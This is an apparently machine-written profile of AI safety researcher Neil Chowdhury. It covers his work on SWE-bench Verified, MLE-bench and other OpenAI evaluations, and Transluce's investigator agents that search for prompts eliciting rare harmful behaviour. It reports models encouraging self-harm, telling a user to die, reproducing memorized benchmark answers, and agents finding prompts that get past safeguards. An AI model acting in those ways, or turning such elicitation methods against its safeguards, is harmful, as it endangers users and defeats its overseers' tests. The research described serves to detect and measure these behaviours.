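# Neil Chowdhury: from OpenAI's Preparedness team to research at Transluce

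## Education, jobs and collaborators

Neil Chowdhury is an AI safety researcher who designs tests for large language models. He is on the founding team of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Before that he worked at OpenAI on the Preparedness team, which measured whether new models were reaching dangerous levels of capability. His best-known work there is a pair of tests, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which measure how well models do software and machine-learning engineering. In October 2024 he remarked on X that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, was using one of them. At Transluce he trains "investigator agents", models that write prompts meant to bring out rare or harmful behaviour in other models.

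### From chromosomes to neural networks

Chowdhury's first research was in biology. While at Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire, he joined MIT PRIMES, a programme in which mentors guide high-school students through research projects. He hoped for a computer science project, according to Phillips Exeter Academy's *Exeter senior wins $90,000 in science competition* (2022), but the programme gave him a mentor in computational biology. He built a polymer simulation, which treats a chromosome as a long flexible chain and calculates how it folds. He used it to study how chemical changes to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, alter the folding in colon cancer cells. The American Bazaar's *The contest celebrates the next generation of scientific leaders* (2022) reports that he found changes in two of the main processes that pack DNA into the nucleus. The project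 won fifth place in the 2022 Regeneron Science Talent Search, an American competition that drew about 1,800 entrants that year.

He went on to MIT, where he continued his chromosome work with biophysicist Leonid Mirny's group. Chowdhury lists two papers with Mirny on his website, both as a middle author. In one, a team led by George Spracklin mapped contacts between distant stretches of DNA in colon cancer cells and distinguished three states of "silent" chromatin, the parts of the genome a cell keeps largely switched off. The other describes the unusual way silk moth chromosomes occupy separate territories in the nucleus.

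MIT (2025) lists a Neil Chowdhury in its 2025 commencement programme, with a bachelor's degree in physics and a minor in computer science, dated February 2025. By then he had worked at OpenAI and moved to Transluce.

The student research that led to Chowdhury's later career was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes its output. He did most of this research with Sarah Schwettmann, then a research scientist at MIT and later a co-founder of Transluce. Three of their papers date from 2023.

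*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, on which Schwettmann and Chowdhury share first authorship, studies how a language model trained only on text can caption pictures. The model's parameters stay fixed, and a single linear layer, the only part trained, connects it to an image-processing network. Schwettmann and Chowdhury found that the layer's output did not decode into words describing the image, and that the translation happened deeper inside the language model. They traced it to individual neurons that respond to a particular visual concept and push the model towards related words. Switching those neurons off changed the captions, which is better evidence of their role than a correlation between their activity and the picture's content.

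*A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*, or FIND, tests how well language models can explain what a function does. Researchers had begun asking language models to explain what neurons do, but nobody knows the correct explanation for a real neuron to check the answers against. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and their colleagues therefore wrote functions whose behaviour they knew in advance. Some work on numbers, some on strings of text, and some imitate a neuron that responds to a concept. A language model picks inputs, sees the outputs, revises its hypothesis and finally describes the function. The models could often work out the overall rule, but they tended to miss local details, such as a function behaving differently over a small part of its range. This is a serious weakness when one is looking for the exception. Chowdhury later trained investigator agents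 with a similar set-up, in which one model probes another system by choosing its inputs.

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* studies circuits, groups of connected neurons that together recognise something, rather than single neurons. Finding a circuit had mostly required long manual study. Achyuta Rajaram and Chowdhury, the joint first authors, instead started with a few example images of a concept and traced how the activity of neurons in one layer depended on activity in the layer before. The circuits they extracted had a causal effect on the model's output, and the researchers could edit them to defend a model against some images designed to fool it.

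A fourth paper with Schwettmann, *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, appeared in 2024. It presents a method for better finding the picture that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a picture. Some candidates score well against almost any query, so the method subtracts an estimate of that general advantage from each score. Chowdhury said it needs no training and only a few lines of code.

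### The Preparedness team

Chowdhury announced his first day at OpenAI on 17 January 2024, writing that he was joining Aleksander Madry and the Preparedness team. Madry, an MIT professor, led the team at the time. A month earlier, OpenAI had published the first beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would decide whether a new model was safe enough to develop and release.

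That first version tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without people. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It committed to releasing only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that stayed at critical. These commitments depend on tests that are hard enough to detect a dangerous ability and accurate enough to make the ratings meaningful, and building such tests was a large part of the team's work. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, after Chowdhury had left.

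Chowdhury explained in June 2024 how a test of bug-fixing relates to this framework. Software engineering is a "prerequisite skill" for models to operate autonomously and to improve themselves through machine-learning research. A model that cannot repair an ordinary program is unlikely to redesign its own training, so progress in bug-fixing gives some warning that models may become able to do so.

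On his website, Chowdhury describes his time at the company as work on safety for GPT-4o and o1, without detailing his part in either. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. It released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, that September. Chowdhury shares lead authorship of both SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench with James Aung, Jun Shern Chan, Oliver Jaffe, Evan Mays, Dane Sherburn and Giulio Starace, and Madry is the last author on each. Chowdhury was also one of thirteen authors of a study on whether language models help people create biological threats. Tejal Patwardhan, who led that study, later worked with him on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific tasks.

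### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the Preparedness work consisted of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under favorable conditions. Testers may supply tools, good instructions and several attempts. The answers can usually be checked, for example by seeing whether a repaired program passes its tests. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, so a capability score is best treated as a lower bound.

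Propensity is how likely a model is to show a given behaviour in a given situation. For example, any coding agent with access to a user's files can delete them, but the user cares about how often it does so when asked to do something else. Tests of propensity usually have no answer key, so somebody has to define the behaviour in words, and then a person or another model has to read the transcripts and decide whether it occurred.

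For a prompt *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour. The propensity over a class of situations is the average of *p*(*x*) over the prompts that occur in it. The average depends on which prompts are included, so a model can look well behaved on one set and poorly behaved on another.

The other difficulty is that some behaviours are rare. Suppose a behaviour appears in one response out of a million. A test of 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a service that produces ten million responses a day will produce about ten cases daily. Catching such behaviours by running more ordinary tests takes a lot of computation. Searching for prompts where *p*(*x*) is high takes less, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in use, because a prompt that reliably triggers it may be one that hardly anyone would send.

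When the worry is that a malicious person will use a model to write malware, the main unknown is the model's ability, because the person supplies the intention. But a model might also deceive or harm someone who asked for nothing of the kind, and for that danger, measuring its tendency to do so matters at least as much as measuring its ability.

Chowdhury's posts reflect his shift from testing models' capabilities to studying their propensities. In 2024 he wrote about the Preparedness team evaluating models' "abilities as software engineering agents", and in June 2025 he introduced a new method by asking "how likely your AI model is to misbehave". The shift was not complete, since FrontierScience, a capability test, came out after he left OpenAI. Transluce, his current employer, takes a broad view of propensities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes among "behavioral flaws" patterns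 that may undermine a system's reliability or its users' wellbeing, and treats these flaws separately from security vulnerabilities that have a specific technical fix.

### Transluce

Chowdhury announced on 23 October 2024, the day Transluce launched, that he was joining the lab. The next day he wrote that he was glad to "finally share what I've been up to" there, which was training investigator agents. Transluce's *Research* dates the first report on those agents to 23 October, so he must have started some time before the announcement.

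The founders are Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, earned her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, where one of her advisers was Antonio Torralba, a co-author of all three 2023 interpretability papers. Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at Berkeley and a former OpenAI researcher, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a conference biography. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and helped create MMLU, long one of the most common tests of language models. Percy Liang, who supervised Steinhardt's doctorate at Stanford, co-wrote the investigator-agent paper with both founders and its joint first authors, Xiang Lisa Li and Chowdhury.

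At its launch, Transluce set out to make tools that help people see how AI models work and guide those models for the public's benefit. It promised to publish the code and to design the tools to keep up as models grow. The argument for a separate organisation is that companies have a commercial interest in the results of their own safety tests, so outsiders need the means to check them. Transluce has about 20 employees, according to its company profile on Built In. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work.

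Chowdhury's title is member of technical staff. Grant Sanderson, who makes 3Blue1Brown's mathematics videos, met him at a whiteboard and was impressed that he treated the search for bad behaviour as a systematic reinforcement-learning problem, in which a model learns from extremely rare rewards. Sanderson's comment appears on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page for partner organisations, so his praise warrants some scepticism, but he identifies the technical difficulty correctly.

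He also mentors in MATS, a research training programme for people entering AI safety. MATS's page *Neil Chowdhury* lists his fields as capability and propensity evaluations, interpretability and "misalignment science", the study of how models come to pursue goals their developers did not intend. He mentors the Transluce group with Steinhardt and Schwettmann, and fellows get more than two hours of individual meetings a week. The projects offered on MATS's page *Transluce* include tools for drawing out model behaviour, methods for searching very long agent transcripts, and more reliable judge models, which read a transcript and decide whether a behaviour occurred.

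Transluce's independence from the companies it studies depends partly on its funding. According to the registered charity's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing, and as of November 2026 the lab had carried out no paid evaluations. This creates less of a conflict of interest than selling audits to those companies would, but more than a third of the year's revenue still came from people who work at two of them.

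The policy also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. Past employment alone does not disqualify someone, which is relevant at Transluce because Steinhardt and Chowdhury both used to work at OpenAI. Staff must still report potential conflicts, and Transluce can respond by recusing them or supervising them more closely.

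Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, sets out a plan to place Transluce staff inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI will cover the computing costs but pay no fee. It must approve each person Transluce sends, and it can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI has not released. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version. Transluce did not name the staff who will go.

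## Tests of capability built at OpenAI

On 13 August 2024, the day OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, Chowdhury repeated his point that models need to be good at software engineering before they can act on their own or improve themselves. SWE-bench, by then the standard test of this skill, scored models too low. If he is right, that was a safety problem, because a company relying on the test might think those abilities were further off than they were.

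### Repairing SWE-bench

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and other researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the files. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the patch has to pass both. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else.

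The project's developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other changes that solve the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work, but the scikit-learn developers decided to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning that says so in their exact words. They chose those words in a discussion the model can't see, so the model could write a sensible fix and still fail.

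Some issues were also too vague to show what the developers wanted, and some test environments were so unreliable that correct patches failed. The Preparedness team had already worked with SWE-bench's creators on the environments, and in June 2024 they moved the benchmark to Docker, software that gives every run the same set-up.

To find the unfair tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all.

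This rule also discards sound tasks. If each developer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, three developers would throw out 27% of them. OpenAI accepted that loss so it could trust the remaining tasks. About 540 passed, and the team kept 500, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long, and 196 would take under 15 minutes.

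GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original, using the best publicly available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Easier tasks could explain some of the gain, so OpenAI also compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within those groups too, most clearly among the easier tasks, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

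Chowdhury comes first in the list of 16 authors, but he and the next five contributed equally. Jimenez and Yang are also co-authors.

### Why OpenAI abandoned it

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

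They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a code-checking tool, fail any patch that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, and the remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

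The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. Even so, a model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, barely above the record at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This suggested contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the problems or their solutions in training. In its written reasoning on one task from Django, a web framework, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

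OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, adjusting the prompts over 15 turns to reveal what the models had memorized. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they were unlikely to have guessed. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave the exact correction after seeing only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so the share of a model's score that came from memory is unknown.

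OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer tasks drawn from code repositories in a similar way. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that found many of the same faults in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

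Some of the broken SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, while others have tests too thin to catch incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of a model's 80.3% score must come from broken tasks.

Human checking improved SWE-bench but didn't keep it reliable for long. Any one of three developers could veto a task, yet at least 82 bad tasks got through. These mattered less in 2024, when GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, so bad tasks can account for most of its failures. Reviewers also find an unfair test more easily once a strong model has written a reasonable solution and failed it. Benchmarks therefore need rechecking as models improve. Contamination needs a different remedy, such as keeping problems private, because even a fair task is a poor test of a model that has seen the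 answer. OpenAI had warned of this risk when it released SWE-bench Verified.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, tests whether agents can train machine-learning models, which is closer to AI research than fixing bugs is. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took the benchmark's tasks from Kaggle, a site that runs competitions in building predictive models. Chowdhury's second place in the author list has no significance, since he is one of seven equal first authors listed in random order. The seven are Mays and the six people who shared equal credit for SWE-bench Verified.

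The team started from 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those run by Kaggle's users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. Some involve images or text, and others are scientific problems, such as predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. The team estimated that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time to train the models.

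Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so for many competitions the team made a new test set from the public training data. MLE-bench compares the agent's score with the results of the people who entered the original competition, and awards a medal if the agent would have ranked high enough. The thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
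|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 extra teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 extra teams |

The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. The comparison with people is imperfect, because an agent can use techniques that didn't exist when some of the competitions took place.

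Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. It could check the format of its answers but not their scores. Chan and colleagues first ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which is designed for Kaggle and repeatedly prompts the model to improve its earlier programs. With the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts, and often stopped long before its time ran out. Of the other models they then ran in AIDE, o1-preview did best, with medals in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

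More computing power made little difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% with no graphics processor and 10.2% with two, and in the logs they read, the researchers found no attempt to use the second. Raising the time limit to 100 hours brought its score to 11.8%.

Repeated attempts helped much more. Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at a competition and wins a medal in *c* of them. If one picks *k* of those attempts at random, the chance that at least one won a medal is

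1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. An agent that wins in 4 of 16 attempts has a 25% chance with one attempt and a 96% chance with eight. Averaged over all 75 competitions, eight attempts raised o1-preview's score from 16.9% to 34.1%. The gain was no larger because o1-preview rarely or never won a medal in many of the competitions. The figure also counts a competition as won if any attempt succeeds, whereas a real user would have to work out which attempt to submit.

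Kaggle's competitions and many winning solutions are public, so Chan and colleagues checked for contamination. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by the probability it assigned to the words of the competition page and popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and higher scores. When they rewrote the descriptions to hide where the tasks came from, GPT-4o's score fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. A plagiarism detector found no medal-winning program that closely matched the public ones. These results suggest that contamination did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but later models may have seen more of the material or remember it better.

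A different problem turned up after release in four competitions, where the files that agents receive reveal some or all of the answers. In one, agents predict whether an online request for free pizza succeeded, but a data field naming the giver reveals the outcome. In April 2026, the leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page marked entries whose developers acknowledged using such leaks. The top entry, at 77.8%, had this mark, while the best entry without it scored 61.3%. OpenAI has put off the repairs until a second version so that existing scores remain comparable.

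By November 2026, the highest medal rate in the standard 24 hours was 70.7%, set by an earlier system and matched by *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *Pro² Agent* reached 76.0% in 48 hours, the highest rate reported on the full benchmark without test-set feedback. Both of its results come from single runs, on a more powerful processor than the 2024 agents had. *ScienceFlow* (2026) scored slightly lower, at 70.2%, but that is an average of three 24-hour runs.

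Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported 80.0% in *Praxist*, but they used the official grader to choose the best acceptable attempt at each competition. Their figure is therefore closer to a score from many attempts than to a leaderboard score, and they do not compare it with the leaderboard. In their tests, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 73.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, although general-purpose scaffolds had scored far below AIDE in 2024.

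Repeated attempts also seem to help less than they did in 2024, when six attempts roughly doubled the scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview. The ScienceFlow agent won a medal in at least one of its three runs in 72.0% of competitions, less than two percentage points above its average for a single run. The number of attempts differs, but the small gain suggests that today's agents mostly fail at the same competitions each time.

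MLE-bench tests only part of a researcher's job. Its Kaggle competitions supply a clear problem, tidy data and a metric to improve. Chan and colleagues point out that AI researchers often have to work these out for themselves.

### Biological threats and expert science

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which lists Chowdhury as fourth author, was a controlled trial of GPT-4. It came out on 31 January 2024, two weeks after he joined, so most of the work probably happened before he arrived.

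The trial's 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model marked the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale.

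Access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects, so it did not rule out that GPT-4 helped. OpenAI noted that missing a real danger can do more harm than a false alarm, which makes the usual standard of significance a poor safety threshold.

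Wang, Lin and colleagues published *FrontierScience* much later, in January 2026, and Chowdhury is fifth of the seven authors. The public version has 100 short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads and 60 research problems, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours. Olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the first set, and working scientists wrote the second.

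The writers produced new problems to reduce contamination, and OpenAI kept several hundred private so it could later check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. Research answers earn up to ten points under a written rubric, and seven points count as a success. GPT-5 did the grading, and Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between model and human judgments made with the rubrics.

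In these first results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad set, and GPT-5 tied for first on the research set. The comparison between companies is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the team discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's own models solved easily. OpenAI and its rivals have since released stronger models, so the January scores are a baseline rather than a measure of current ability.

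### AI speeding up AI research

In 2024 Chowdhury treated progress in software engineering as an early sign that models might one day improve themselves. Two years later, researchers can look for such self-improvement directly. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal company data and interviews with about 15 employees.

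METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

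This is good evidence for part of Chowdhury's concern. AI now appears to help a leading company build better AI faster, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace rising further over the next year. But the speed-up comes from people and models working together, which is far short of a model redesigning itself alone. The estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it has much the same limitation as SWE-bench and MLE-bench.

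In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, so the danger may have been closer than the company's own safety assessment suggested.

Outsiders cannot check this evidence the way they can check SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks anyone can download. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

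## Training models to search for rare behaviour

A fixed set of test questions easily misses rare behaviour. If 500 conversations contain no cases, that is good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%. Users therefore often find such behaviour before testers do. *Model diff amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the examples of ChatGPT encouraging self-mutilation and Gemini telling a user to die. Chowdhury's approach is to train an investigator agent to find the prompts that lead to such responses before users do.

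### Working backwards from a response

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) began with the simplest version of the task, which was to find a prompt *x* that would make the subject model produce exactly a chosen text *y*. Searching from scratch for each text is slow because the number of possible prompts is enormous, so they trained an investigator on many examples to propose prompts for texts it had not seen.

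The investigator's training aims to maximise

average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) + β₁ × entropy − β₂ × cross-entropy.

The first term is the log of the probability that the subject model produces *y* after *x*. Entropy measures how widely the investigator spreads its choices over different prompts. Cross-entropy is high when the prompts are improbable as text, so subtracting it discourages the gibberish that some earlier search methods produce. The two β values set the weights on diversity and fluency. If both are 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule, proposing each prompt in proportion to the prompt's probability as text multiplied by the probability that it leads to *y*.

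Li and colleagues began by running the subject model on a large number of existing prompts and training the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. This data was easy to produce because it only required running the subject model, with no need to search for a prompt that would produce a given response. After this stage, the investigator's prompts were usually on the right topic but did not reliably produce the right words.

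The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The investigator writes several prompts for the same text, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that gives the text a higher probability. This training makes the prompts more effective but also more alike. In some runs the investigator mostly learned to tell the subject model to repeat the text, which works but reveals little about the model.

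To get more variety, Li and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with a penalty based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. In round *i*, the reward for a prompt is

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ log *m*(*x* | *y*),

where *m* is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the first investigator always asks for repetition, such requests have a high probability under *m* and now earn less. The next investigator has to find something else, such as the opening of a passage that naturally continues with *y*. The final system draws on the investigators from all the rounds.

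Li and colleagues tested this on 4,096 passages that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, had itself produced from web text. Higher numbers are better in every column:

| Investigator | Average score | Average of best attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO alone gives the best typical prompt, but the combined system gives the best prompt when a tester can make several attempts. The best attempt matters more for finding rare behaviour, because the tester can discard the ones that fail.

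### From exact words to rubrics

Testers seldom care about exact wording. A model can encourage a dangerous act in many ways, so Li and colleagues extended the method to behaviours described in a rubric. Their rubric consists of a question about the response and the answer they are looking for. A judge model receives the question and the response, and the score is the log of the probability it gives to that answer.

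They split this task between two models. One writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the other uses the method for exact text to search for a prompt that would produce that response. Training a single model to go straight from rubric to prompt gave an average score of −1.13, the same as the first training stage alone. The two-model version scored −0.70, slightly above the −0.77 of the prompts from which the researchers had derived the rubrics.

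They first applied the method to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They took common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and wrote 3,600 rubrics for judging whether a response supported the wrong answer. The subject model was the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. With 25 attempts per rubric, the investigator succeeded at least once for 85% of the rubrics. Combining three rounds of investigators, with a total of 75 attempts per rubric, raised this to 93%.

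The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each prompt worked 7.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 25 attempts would also succeed on 85% of rubrics. The later stages of training added little, since the investigator already reached 81.7% after the first stage.

The examples also show how much the results depend on the rubric. One wrong answer was that bulls become angry at the colour red. The investigator asked about the sights and sounds that matadors use to provoke a bull, and the subject model brought up the red cape without any hint. This was a real error in response to a reasonable question. Another wrong answer was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the subject model continued the story. Its response supports the false claim, as the rubric requires,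 but few people would call it a hallucination.

The second application was to unusual personas. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract descriptions of behaviour from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and turned them into 3,804 rubrics. One describes a person who has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions. The investigator brought out the described persona for 81% of the rubrics, again with 25 attempts each, up from 75.5% after the first stage of training.

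Several of the published prompts are instructions to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who struggles to throw things away, so a subject model that takes on this persona is doing what it was told. The 81% is therefore closer to a measure of how many personas the model can portray than of how likely it is to adopt one unprompted.

Investigator agents can also find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, as Li and colleagues reported in the same paper and Transluce reported again in September 2025.

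### Behaviour that nobody asked for

*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, which Transluce published on 5 June 2025, is about behaviour that appears in response to realistic prompts. The investigator agents are trained with reinforcement learning. An agent writes a prompt, the subject model responds, and the agent receives a reward based on how well the prompt worked. A judge model supplies the main part of that reward by scoring the response against a written description of the behaviour.

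A fluent prompt can still be unrealistic, because it can ask outright for the behaviour. Realism therefore needs a separate standard, which a judge can also apply. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply one in a different search method, instructing their judge to prefer realistic queries and surprising responses. Under that instruction, a request to write a harmful story should rank below a request for advice that gets the same harmful response.

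The subject models in the June 2025 report were Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all open-weight. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. This is stronger evidence of a dangerous tendency than the persona results, because a person in distress could plausibly send such a prompt without wanting that answer.

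Requiring realistic prompts makes the search harder. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in 100 million responses and another once in 100,000. The second is a thousand times better, but a hundred responses to each will almost certainly contain no example. Both prompts will then receive a reward of zero, which gives reinforcement learning no signal to favour the second. Chowdhury and his colleagues needed a reward that could distinguish between two prompts even when neither produced the behaviour in the sampled responses.

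### The propensity bound

Their solution was the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses show a behaviour. To compute it, they take responses from a source that shows the behaviour readily, then correct for how unlikely the subject model was to give them.

For a single prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the subject model gives response *y*. Let *s*(*y*) be 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in *y* and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of the behaviour is the average of *s* over the subject model's responses, written E_p[*s*]. Now let *q* be any other way of choosing responses, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by *q* gives

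E_p[*s*] ≥ E_q[*s* × *p* / *q*].

The two sides are equal if the proposal can produce every response that shows the behaviour. Otherwise, the right-hand side is smaller.

The next step is Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Applying it to the right-hand side gives

log E_p[*s*] ≥ E_q[log *s* + log *p* − log *q*].

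The choice of proposal affects the result. Suppose, for example, that only two possible responses show the behaviour, and the subject model gives them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.001. The true rate is then 0.011.

- A proposal that always gives the first response yields a bound of 0.010. It misses the second response entirely, but that response adds little to the rate.
- A proposal that gives each response half the time yields about 0.0063. The ratio *p*/*q* is 0.02 for the first response and 0.002 for the second, and averaging their logs gives the log of 0.0063.
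- A proposal that gives the first response 10/11 of the time and the second 1/11 of the time yields 0.011, the true rate. Here *p*/*q* is 0.011 for both responses, so averaging the logs loses nothing.

The best proposal therefore gives only responses that show the behaviour, in the same relative proportions as the subject model. A proposal that always gave the same response would yield a uselessly low bound, because responses are long and the probability of any exact wording is tiny. In practice, the proposal can be a version of the subject model modified to show the behaviour more often but otherwise write in much the same way.

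The formula used in training differs in one respect. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, restate the quantity for each response drawn from the proposal as

λ*S* + log *p* − log *q*,

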